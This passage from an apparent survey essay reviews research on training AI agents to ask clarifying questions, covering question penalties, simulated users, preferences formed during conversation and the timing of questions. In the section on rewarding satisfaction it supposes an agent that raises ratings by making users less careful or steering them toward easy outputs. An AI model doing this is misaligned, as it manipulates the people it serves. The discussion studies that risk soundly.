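The policy is then π(*a* | *h*, *c*), so one set of weights can learn to ask when the penalty *c* for a question is low and guess when it is high, even if the request is the same. It can learn to respond to a preference stated in words, such as "don't ask me anything", in the same way. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces a model that responds to the penalty.

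### Preferences stated in words

Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model on software and research tasks. A language model shortened bug reports from an average of 194 words to 11, and research questions from 97 words to 18. The simulated user kept the full versions.

Each user also had one of 20 preferences about being asked, 12 used in training and 8 held out for testing. Several of the 12 concern how much or when to ask. One user wants no questions, another wants at least three, and another will answer only at the beginning. The penalty for a question depends partly on the user. Asking anything of the user who wants no questions subtracts 1, as much as a right answer earns, whereas asking an amateur a technical question subtracts 0.1.

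Effort is scored the same way for everyone. A session loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer (medium effort) and 0.5 for each one that would take work, such as reading code (high effort). It earns 0.05 if the full prompt contains the answers to all its questions (low effort).

Preliminary runs guided these numbers. With no bonus or penalties, the model asked 4.65 questions on average, and 51% of them were good. Penalties alone reduced the average to 0.81 questions, 90% of them good, and adding the bonus gave 1.10 questions, 93% of them good. The average number of good questions fell from 2.39 to 1.02, so the penalties discouraged some good questions too.

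The training formula also limits each attempt's reward to between 0 and 1. On an all-or-nothing task, a right result after one high-effort question scores about 0.5, and a wrong result scores 0 however many such questions came before it. A high-effort question therefore raises the expected reward only if it roughly doubles the chance of success. Questions asked before a failure carry no penalty, although a manager who answered five of them and still got the wrong report would probably consider their time wasted.

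This table shows the results for locating the code that needs changing, starting from vague reports:

| Version | Code located (F1) | Low-effort sessions | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Success and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Success and effort | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |
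| GPT-5, for comparison | 55.8 | 36.6% | 13.0% |

Rewarding task success alone also made the model worse at following users' preferences than it was before training. The other two rewards partly conflict. The version trained without the preference reward had the most low-effort sessions, perhaps because it is hard to find three easy questions for a user who insists on three. On the research tasks, the full method raised the share of low-effort sessions only from 37.6% to 47.7%.

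Sun and colleagues call the low-effort score "proactivity", but it measures how little work the user had to do, not how much initiative the agent took. They count a session as high-effort if the agent guesses wrong without asking, since the user then has to find and correct the mistake. Oddly, the preference score averages only sessions in which the agent asked something, so it leaves out sessions in which the agent obeyed a request for no questions.

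During training, the model first learned to ask more questions, then to ask better ones. It went from 0.5 to 1.2 questions per session, mostly low-effort ones. Medium-effort questions became more common and then rarer, while high-effort ones stayed negligible. Without the effort reward, medium- and high-effort questions both kept increasing. On the software task, the trained model asked whenever the request was vague, up from half the time before training, but still rarely asked when the request was complete.

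These skills carried over to other simulated users. GPT-5-Nano played the user in training. When each of four other models took its place, the localization score was between 54.7 and 58.1, and the share of low-effort sessions was between 74.9% and 89.5%. The model also got better at fixing bugs from vague reports, though it wasn't trained on bug fixing. Its success rate on those reports rose from 29% to about 36%, but on complete reports it fell from 55.8% to about 53%.

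Training also made the model better at following the eight held-out preferences, but those are all about the form of a question, such as writing it in Italian, in capital letters or with a joke. The experiment didn't test the separate skill of judging how often to interrupt someone with an unfamiliar preference about interruptions.

### What programmers thought of the trained model

Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with three agents on 100 bugs each. The trained model averaged an overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained version and 3.79 for GPT-5. It fixed 71% of the bugs, while the untrained version fixed 70% and GPT-5 fixed 85%. Since the trained and untrained versions fixed nearly the same share, people probably rated the trained one higher because of how it interacted with them.

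The trained model asked questions in 98% of its sessions, and in 79% of cases participants considered the number about right. They more often thought the other two agents asked too little. But they also reported more high-effort questions from the trained model than from the others, though training had penalized these heavily. Some complained that the agent asked generic or repeated questions and went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. The simulator's estimate of effort evidently differed from the effort people felt.

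Participants could also see the full bug report and the correct fix, so answering was easier for them than it would be for someone who had only noticed that a program wasn't working properly.

### A price stated as a number

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, gave the model an explicit price. Their assistant can answer directly, list answers for several possible meanings, or ask one clarifying question before doing either. Its reward is

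*R* = accuracy − α × questions − β × words in the answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The prompt includes both penalties, with α set to 0, 2 or 20 and β to 0.1, 0.7 or 5. Suppose the agent is 85% sure that the manager means calendar quarters. Asking raises its expected accuracy by 15 points, so it should ask when α is 0 or 2 and guess when α is 20. If it is 70% sure, asking raises its expected accuracy by 30 points, so it should ask at all three values of α.

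One copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B plays the assistant and another plays the user, which is why the paper calls the method self-play. Only the assistant is trained. For each query, the two hold 192 conversations with randomly chosen penalties. The program finds the sequence of actions that scored highest on average across the query's possible meanings, then trains the assistant to imitate the best conversations that used that sequence. Averaging prevents a lucky guess from looking like a good strategy. The assistant goes through three rounds of this training.

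The researchers tested the method on general-knowledge questions and on PACIFIC, the financial-table questions that CIGAsk also used. On ambiguous PACIFIC queries, the trained assistant received an average reward of 54.3. The average was 45.5 for always asking, 42.4 for always answering directly, and 11.5 for the untrained model with the same instructions.

Training also made the assistant respond to the price. The paper gives exact figures for a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, after one round of training on PACIFIC. The table shows how often it asked a question at each price:

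| Version | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 19.8% | 17.9% | 17.4% |
| Prompt with written reasoning | 36.8% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| Trained | 35.4% | 29.4% | 12.2% |

The untrained versions hardly reacted to the penalty for asking questions, even when they wrote out their reasoning first. On general-knowledge questions, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model asked more as the penalty increased. The trained 2-billion-parameter model asked about two-thirds fewer questions at the highest penalty than at the lowest.

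Even when asking carried no penalty, the trained model asked questions in only about a third of conversations. Half of the PACIFIC queries were clear, and the answer to an unnecessary question can confuse a small language model, even though it would never hurt an ideal agent on average. When the researchers forced the 9-billion-parameter model to ask about every clear query, its accuracy fell from 71.5 to 68.9.

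Berant and colleagues also tested penalties for asking that the assistant hadn't seen in training, and it asked less as the penalty rose. They describe its behavior as falling smoothly between what it did at the neighboring trained penalties. This is evidence of interpolation, and it doesn't show what the assistant would do at a penalty of 100. Because the assistant could ask at most one question, the penalty could affect whether it asked but not how many questions it asked.

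The reward depends only on accuracy and penalties, with no labels or grades for questions. Like Dai and colleagues' penalty per turn, this approach counts as end-to-end learning in the loose sense and comes fairly close to the strict one. It also answers the objection that a model with one set of weights can make only one trade-off, at least for small models and short conversations.

### Finding out the price

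Someone still has to decide how much weight to give an interruption, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring that weight from users' feedback to future work. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) calculate the weights at which the best choice changes, instead of choosing one. They tested eight models on customer service and shopping, with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question uses 1 unit of attention, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it isn't worth asking.

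Limiting the agents to three questions cut this cost by 36% but lowered the task score by 2.8 points out of 100. A user is better off with the limit if they would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of cost; otherwise, they should let the agent ask freely.

The number of questions measures only part of the burden on the user. Two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. The judged value of the questions alone predicted their choices almost as well (73.6%), while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance (56.7%). People seem to mind pointless questions more than long ones, but a fixed penalty like α treats all questions the same.

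The right number of questions also depends on how well the model asks them, so a manager should accept more from an agent that asks good ones. When they could ask freely, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than seven points per unit of attention, while the other six models gained at most 3.3. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. With a penalty of three points per unit of attention, the best limit was two or three questions for the three most efficient models and one for the rest.

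Most users won't say what they prefer or how much they mind being interrupted, but they show it by how they react, for example by correcting the agent or ignoring a reminder. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can learn from such reactions. They built four simulated users from television characters and gave each one preferences on 14 matters, such as how independently the agent should act and how it should ask for missing information. Some preferences differed between work and personal life, and some changed during the 99 sessions, which covered four simulated months.

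Without memory of earlier sessions, agents chose the setting the user preferred 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Keeping notes in a file raised this to 59.2%. Three systems that searched stored conversations for relevant passages didn't help, because they mostly retrieved what had happened rather than how the user had felt about it. When a user's preferences differed between work and personal life, though, agents that kept notes applied the preference from one to the other about 27% of the time.

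Agents nearly always chose correctly when told the preference, so learning it was the main difficulty. But they didn't always act on it. For the five hardest settings, only 60% of replies after a correct choice met the standard. In the two of these settings that concern how the agent gathers missing information, the agents mostly asked too little and made assumptions, as they do by default. Li and colleagues didn't train the agents to use these preferences, so training like Berant and colleagues' might help them act on preferences they know.

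An assistant can also learn a user's tolerance for interruptions from ratings. In *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an assistant offered suggestions to 32 simulated people at home, who rated the content, frequency, timing and manner of each one. Its average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4 as it adapted to each person. However, the assistant was recommending things like books, not asking clarifying questions. It also received a steady supply of ratings, and asking a busy manager for a rating each time would add more interruptions.

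### When the stakes change within a task

An agent that knows how valuable the manager's time is must still weigh it against the harm a mistake would do. Dong and colleagues criticize confidence-based rules for ignoring differences in stakes, and the rewards described in this section have a similar weakness. For example, Berant and colleagues give every fully accurate answer 100 points, whether it settles a bet or goes to a board of directors.

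A developer could correct for this by lowering the penalties. If a right answer matters ten times as much as usual, dividing both penalties by ten leads to the same best choice as multiplying the value of accuracy by ten. An assistant trained on several penalty levels could then ask more about the board report without further training.

But that sets one number for the whole conversation, and the stakes can differ between questions. Asking about the sales report's chart colors takes as much of the manager's time as asking about the type of quarter, but only a mistake about the quarter could mislead the board. The agent has to recognize that difference on its own. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, even GPT-6.1 Sol was only somewhat more likely to ask about facts that mattered than about ones that didn't.

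## Simulated users and goals that are not yet formed

In most of this training, a language model plays the user. Simulated users behave differently from people, so the policy may learn to handle the simulator rather than people. Developers also give the simulator a finished goal before the conversation starts, but people often work out what they want along the way. A flawless imitation of someone who already knows their goal would solve only the first problem.

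### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, with 451 people. GPT-5.2 was the agent, and it handled the same 165 tasks with these people and with 31 simulators. It succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose language models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest of them.

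The simulators were too cooperative. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulator often supplied a full name, email address, order number and date in one message. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15.3% for people, and rarely wrote short messages. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to real customers, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. When the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to act more like the people they had observed, some habits improved but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

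Other comparisons have had similar results. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that in conversational search, a simulated user averaged 37.5 words per message and real users averaged 12.8. For *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), Wang, Geng and colleagues collected about 4,000 conversations on planning tasks such as trips and recipes. People tended to refine a plan step by step, whereas simulated users more often requested the whole plan at once.

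These differences could lead an agent to ask too little or too much. If simulated users volunteer every detail, the agent has little reason to ask. If they hold details back but answer every question exactly, it will overvalue asking. Suppose a simulated manager always replies "fiscal" or "calendar", but 40% of real managers reply "the usual one", which doesn't help the agent. The question is then worth 3 in training but only 1.8 in real use. If the penalty for asking is 2, the trained agent will ask when it should guess.

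Results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-4o agent succeeded on 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues then chose 18 tasks on which the agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50%, and gave them to people in four countries. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. When tasks of similar difficulty were compared, simulated success rates differed from real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the white participants and 20.3 for the Black participants. Among people aged 18 to 34, the simulation also matched participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria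 less closely than it matched speakers of Standard American English. Some of each gap may be due to chance, because the researchers measured difficulty with only five simulated runs per task, but this limitation would affect every group.

Both studies tested existing agents without training any, so they support the empirical objection only indirectly. There is also some evidence against it. CollabLLM and the model that Sun and colleagues trained both learned from simulated users, and real people rated them higher than the untrained versions.

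### Training with more realistic users

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection by training copies of one assistant that differed only in who played the user. The assistant was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, and two language models scored each whole conversation.

One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to role-play a user. A second was the same model, also given a personality trait such as impatience. A third was the same model trained to imitate the users in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

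They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. At each turn, participants picked the reply they preferred from two anonymous assistants, and the conversation continued from that reply. The researchers also compared the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. The last two columns of the table give the language-model judges' scores out of 100.

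| Simulated user in training | Preferred to untrained assistant by people | Win rate over untrained assistant on WildBench | Score with role-playing user | Score with a new user model trained on real chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Role-playing | 50.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-playing with personalities | not tested | 61.3% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Trained on real chats | 58.1% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

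As the objection predicts, training with the plain role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. An assistant trained with the more realistic user did about as well as the role-play-trained assistant with the role-playing user and much better with the realistic one. People preferred it to the role-play-trained assistant 57.3% of the time.

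Using a larger model to role-play the user didn't significantly help. But when the simulator was trained on real chats, increasing its size from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one on WildBench from 67.9% to 75.0%.

The experiment provides less evidence about clarifying questions, because the judges scored the general quality of the replies and participants chose the reply they liked better. The assistant could therefore improve without asking better questions. WildBench also comes from the same collection of chats as the simulator's training data, which may favor the assistant trained with that simulator. The preferences of the 283 people are better evidence, although a 58.1% win rate is a modest gain.

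*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also found that an assistant trained with a learned simulator did better on WildBench than one trained with a prompted simulator. Another option is to use several simulators. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing, and found that combining simulators with different habits came closer to the range of real user behavior.

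Learned simulators aren't always more realistic. The ones Zhou and colleagues tested resembled real customers less than the best general-purpose models did, apparently because they struggled to follow detailed instructions about what to buy or return. They might be a poor choice for training an agent on tasks with exact requirements. The empirical objection is serious, but better data and tests with people can reduce the problem.

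### When there is no finished goal to find

Even the people in the customer-service studies had fully formed goals, because the researchers told them what to book or return. A baker who asks an agent for a "modern but warm" logo may not. If the agent asks whether the lettering should be geometric or handwritten, the baker might not know. The baker might form more specific preferences only after seeing some sketches, such as disliking the wheat sheaf that appears in most of them, liking one with uneven handwriting, and wanting the logo to look nothing like the one at the café next door.

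The manager who wants fiscal quarters knows the goal from the start, as assistance games assume, but the baker doesn't. If the baker's taste depends on which sketches the agent shows, the agent changes the reward as well as learning about it, so the usual calculation of the value of information no longer applies. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues more broadly against aligning AI to any fixed description of human values, including the one in assistance games.

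*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews psychological evidence that people often construct preferences while being asked about them. Research on design and writing describes a similar process, in which people come to understand a problem by trying out solutions.

People may not have formed all their preferences even when buying a sweater. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline and material. Participants could answer directly, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions directly. Participants could state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

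Saracay and colleagues built a shopping benchmark around simulated users with the same limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the user's preferences at the start. When it had to talk with a user who hadn't formed most of those preferences, the agent and user together chose the right item 27.6% of the time. Sometimes the agent recommended the right item but hadn't taught the user enough to recognize it.

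Starting with a draft may not always be best. *When and How to Ask* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, found that people preferred questions about general attributes early in a conversation and specific items later, once their preferences were clearer.

### Questions that shape the answer

If people form a preference while answering, the wording of the question can affect which preference they form. Slovic describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino that used these two bets:

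- An 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- A 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

People were offered two bets, one safer and one riskier, each worth 9 chips on average. They chose the two about equally often, but when they had to name a selling price for each, they priced the riskier one higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher. People seem to focus on the amount they could win when naming a price, and on the chance of winning when choosing. An assistant that asked people to choose would therefore often reach the opposite conclusion from one that asked for prices.

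Researchers have also tried to use this effect deliberately. In an experiment for *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared two paths through a task, and only the question differed between groups. The researchers chose "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage one kind of judgment and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage a different kind.

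Choosing can also strengthen a preference. *I Want It That Way* (2023) cites research showing that after people choose an option, they like its attributes more and those of the rejected options less. If the agent makes the baker pick between geometric and handwritten lettering, the baker may become attached to an answer that began as a guess. If the baker later approved a handwritten logo, that would then be weak evidence that the agent had found out what the baker wanted.

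Not every preference is this fragile. Some experiments eliminated the reversals by having people trade repeatedly, with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists signs that a preference is genuine, such as stability over time and across different wordings. The preferences of a manager who orders the same sales report every quarter would probably show these signs, while those of someone commissioning a first logo might not. The conceptual objection is therefore strongest for new and open-ended work. It also applies to hand-written rules that make an agent ask before it starts.

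### Rewarding satisfaction at the end

One reply is that training could reward the agent if the baker is happy with the finished logo, however the baker came to like it, without comparing the logo to a hidden goal. This assumes that the baker's satisfaction at the end reflects how good the logo is, and that the agent can't raise that satisfaction in ways the baker would object to.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) give reason to doubt the first assumption. They asked 180 people to judge an assistant's plans for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Each person saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

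People who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant and felt that it understood them better. But they reviewed each plan for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39%. They were especially likely to accept faults in parts of the plan that the questions had covered.

Some of the extra satisfaction was deserved, because the plans followed the preferences people had just stated, while the other group's plans followed randomly chosen ones. But a reward for satisfaction would also favor questions that make people less careful. After the manager answers "fiscal", for example, they may assume the agent has the dates right and not notice that October is missing.

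Satisfaction can also fade. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences changed while they were making a decision, and that these changes disappeared within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Suppose the baker would rate one polished logo 9 today and 5 next month, but would rate a logo developed through several rough sketches 8 both times. A reward based on today's rating favors the polished logo. Waiting a month would give a better signal but slow training, and a simulated baker's later rating would only be a guess.

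The second assumption raises the harder problem of whose judgment should count. An agent judged by the baker's initial taste gets no credit for helping the baker discover something better. Judging it by the baker's final taste instead lets it benefit from steering the baker toward logos that are easy to make. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define the agent's objective when it can influence what people want. Each one either risks allowing undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious to be practical.

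### Simulating users whose goals change

Another reply is to build simulated users who don't know everything they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts with a finished work, such as a story, and has a language model list everything it contains and arrange these details in a tree, from general to specific. "Includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet" and then to "includes a cat". At first the simulated user knows only a few of the general wishes. It discovers a more specific one when the assistant asks about it specifically or shows it in a draft, but a broad question like "What type of pet?" gets no useful answer.

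The assistant earns 1 point for each wish the user discovers and loses up to 1 point for a long reply. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model helped simulated users discover 45.2% of the wishes that counted in creative writing, compared with 35.2% before training and 39.0% with a prompt alone. CollabLLM did slightly worse than the model it was built from, because it often asked questions that these users couldn't answer.

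Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. The groups were so small that the difference between 84% and 80% is about one person. Some participants liked how the trained model anticipated their ideas, while others found its options overwhelming.

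This method assumes that the user's final goal already exists, even if the user isn't aware of it. The simulated user can discover only what was in the original story, so an assistant that inspired a different but equally good story would get no credit for it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model how people discover goals, not how they construct them. They also assume that people never abandon a wish once they discover it. That may be reasonable for short writing sessions, since only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a real reversal. But someone choosing a research question over several months might change direction many times.

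In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), simulated users do change their minds. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, then switch to Brooklyn, then ask to book a table. After six changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. But the researchers wrote each conversation backward from an ordinary test problem, so it always ended at a goal with a known answer.

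The shopping benchmark has a fixed target item too. A fixed target lets a program score the result, which makes training on thousands of conversations practical. Without one, the developer has to rely on someone's judgment of the result, which brings back the problems with rewarding satisfaction.

### Learning from real use

The remaining option is to learn from people doing their own work. This avoids having to invent a goal or a theory of how goals form, but it assumes that what people do and say reveals whether the agent helped them. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains user models on real chats, people typically leave a conversation without giving explicit feedback. If a baker asks for a logo and then stops replying, they may have got one they can use, or they may have given up.

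The feedback people do give can be unreliable. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from data on whether prompts to an AI are harmful, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

Training a simulator on real chats only partly avoids the need to give it a finished goal. Suh and colleagues had a language model read each completed WildChat conversation and summarize what the user wanted, then gave the simulator that summary at the start. If the user had worked out the goal during the conversation, the simulated user began with knowledge that the real user didn't yet have. The summaries are general and omit many details, but they still draw on the whole conversation.

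Recorded chats also show only how people reacted to the assistants they had. If those assistants rarely asked questions or showed rough sketches, the chats contain little evidence of how people would respond to either. A company could collect that evidence as NJFun's designers did, by having the agent choose at random between reasonable options with real users. The company could check a month later whether the baker still uses the logo. But each result would take a month, and some customers would get worse help while the agent was learning.

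## When to check in during a long task

Most of the training described so far uses short conversations, in which the agent asks before starting work or not at all. An agent that works for an hour also has to decide when to ask. Some gaps in the instructions become apparent only once the work has started, as in HiL-Bench, and others arise only when the user changes their mind. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests how web agents respond when users add to, revise or retract parts of a request during a run, by default 60% of the way through.

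Meanwhile, an agent that has guessed wrong keeps producing work that it may have to throw away. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gives an example very similar to the sales report one: an agent spends 30 actions building a table before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters. Asking at step two could have prevented that wasted work. A late question can also be more disruptive, because a manager who was free when making the request may be busy an hour later.

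### How waiting changes the value of an answer

The same paper describes the lost work with a quantity called commitment. Let *d* be the missing information, and let *C*_d(*t*) be the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on it. The value of getting the answer at time *t* then has an upper limit:

VoI_d(*t*) ≤ VoI_d(0) × (1 − *C*_d(*t*))

In the original example, the question about quarters is worth 3 at the start. Suppose two of the agent's first eight actions depend on the type of quarter. Then *C* is 0.25, and the answer is worth at most 2.25. If 12 of the first 16 actions depend on the type of quarter, the answer is worth at most 0.75 after those 16 actions. If interrupting the manager has a penalty of 1, the question may still be worth asking after eight actions but not after 16.

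This bound is a modeling assumption that doesn't hold for every task. It treats each dependent action as permanent, which fits an email to the board but not a database query that the agent can rerun in seconds. If the agent's first action were a query with calendar dates in it, *C* would be 1 and the bound would wrongly imply that the answer was worthless. The bound is more useful for predicting how quickly answers about different kinds of information lose value. An answer about the goal should lose value quickly because a misunderstood goal affects nearly everything the agent does next, while an answer about a missing data source should stay useful longer because it affects only the steps that use the data.

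Waiting to ask can also help. Suppose the agent could spend its first three actions searching old reports, with a 50% chance of settling the question. If it asks immediately, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. If it searches first and asks only when the search fails, it averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5. None of the three actions depends on the type of quarter, so the agent loses no work by waiting. The best time to ask is often after the agent has searched for the answer but before it does anything that depends on it.

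### Giving agents the answer at different times

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, released in May 2026 by researchers at the accounting firm PwC, measured how quickly answers lose value. The researchers used 84 task variants with information removed. They ran each task with full instructions to see how many actions it normally took. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the researchers then ran the incomplete version and inserted the missing information as a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. One message read, "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

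The experiment included more than 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2. The benchmarks were MCP-Atlas (short tasks that use outside tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs). The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means what to deliver, "input" means which data to use, and "constraint" means a rule the result must follow.

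| Benchmark | Missing | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas | Input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| TheAgentCompany | Goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany | Input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
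| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through the task as at the start. It had lost most of its value by 30%, and it made no difference by 70%. Information about the input helped less at first, but its value faded more gradually, as the researchers had predicted.

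The paper's abstract goes further, with the claim that any kind of answer in the second half of a run is worse than no answer. Across every kind of information and all three benchmarks, only six of the 22 results for answers at 70% or 90% support this. Four are the same as no answer and 12 are better. The 12 include all eight results on SWE-Bench Pro, perhaps because an agent can revise code more easily than it can restart a chain of tool calls. Some of the six worse results may be due to chance. For example, the fall from 0.33 to 0.25 for input on MCP-Atlas amounts to about two of 28 combinations of model and task.

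Late answers still led to extra work. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that got the answer 10% of the way through had already taken an average of 0.7 actions that didn't appear in the run with full instructions, compared with 10.4 for agents that got it 90% of the way through. The agents may have learned something useful from some of those actions, so these figures are upper limits on the waste.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared asking questions before the work with asking throughout it. It used 100 tasks built from real software jobs on the freelancing site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A simulated client knew the full requirements and answered the agent's questions. In one arrangement, the agent asked all its questions before it wrote any code. In the other, it could switch between asking and coding.

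| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% |

The table shows the share of tasks whose software passed every test. Agents that could ask throughout also showed a poorer understanding of the requirements when the researchers questioned them. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents mixed up their old assumptions with the client's newer replies.

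That result strongly favors asking early, but it comes from two of the weaker models in the study. Having a separate phase for questions may also lead an agent to ask more thoroughly, whenever that phase comes. And the simulated client's requirements never changed, whereas real clients reveal some of theirs later. In the original Upwork conversations, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded exchange, and the other 31% came up later.

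### When agents choose to ask

The PwC researchers also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions per model across seven office tasks. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

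The researchers conclude that the models asked about goals too late, but that conclusion rests mostly on the MCP-Atlas results. On the office tasks, even an early answer about the goal didn't raise the success rate. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may time their questions differently.

Anthropic analyzed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted Claude more on harder tasks, but their interruptions increased more slowly than its questions. Overall, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

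People with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of its turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Yet the experienced users were more likely to let it work without approving each action. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for problems. In 32% of interruptions, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, and Claude might have learned some of that sooner by asking at the right time. In another 5%, the person changed the requirements, which Claude could hardly have asked about in advance.

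These figures show that Claude asks more when the work is harder, but they don't measure whether it asks at the right time. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before coding, may affect the results.

### What an interruption does to the user

People who study office work have long known that the timing of an interruption matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites a 2004 experiment by Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey, in which the effects of an interruption depended on when it came during a task. It also cites *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), in which Gloria Mark and colleagues found that interruptions made people work faster and feel more stressed.

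An agent should therefore compare how fast the answer is losing value with how soon the user will be easier to reach. Suppose the answer to the question about quarters is worth 3 points now, but the manager is in a meeting and the penalty for interrupting is 4. In 20 minutes the meeting will end, the penalty will fall to 1, and the answer will still be worth 2.25. Compared with not asking at all, asking now would lose the agent 1 point and asking then would gain it 1.25. While it waits, the agent can compile the two months that both versions share.

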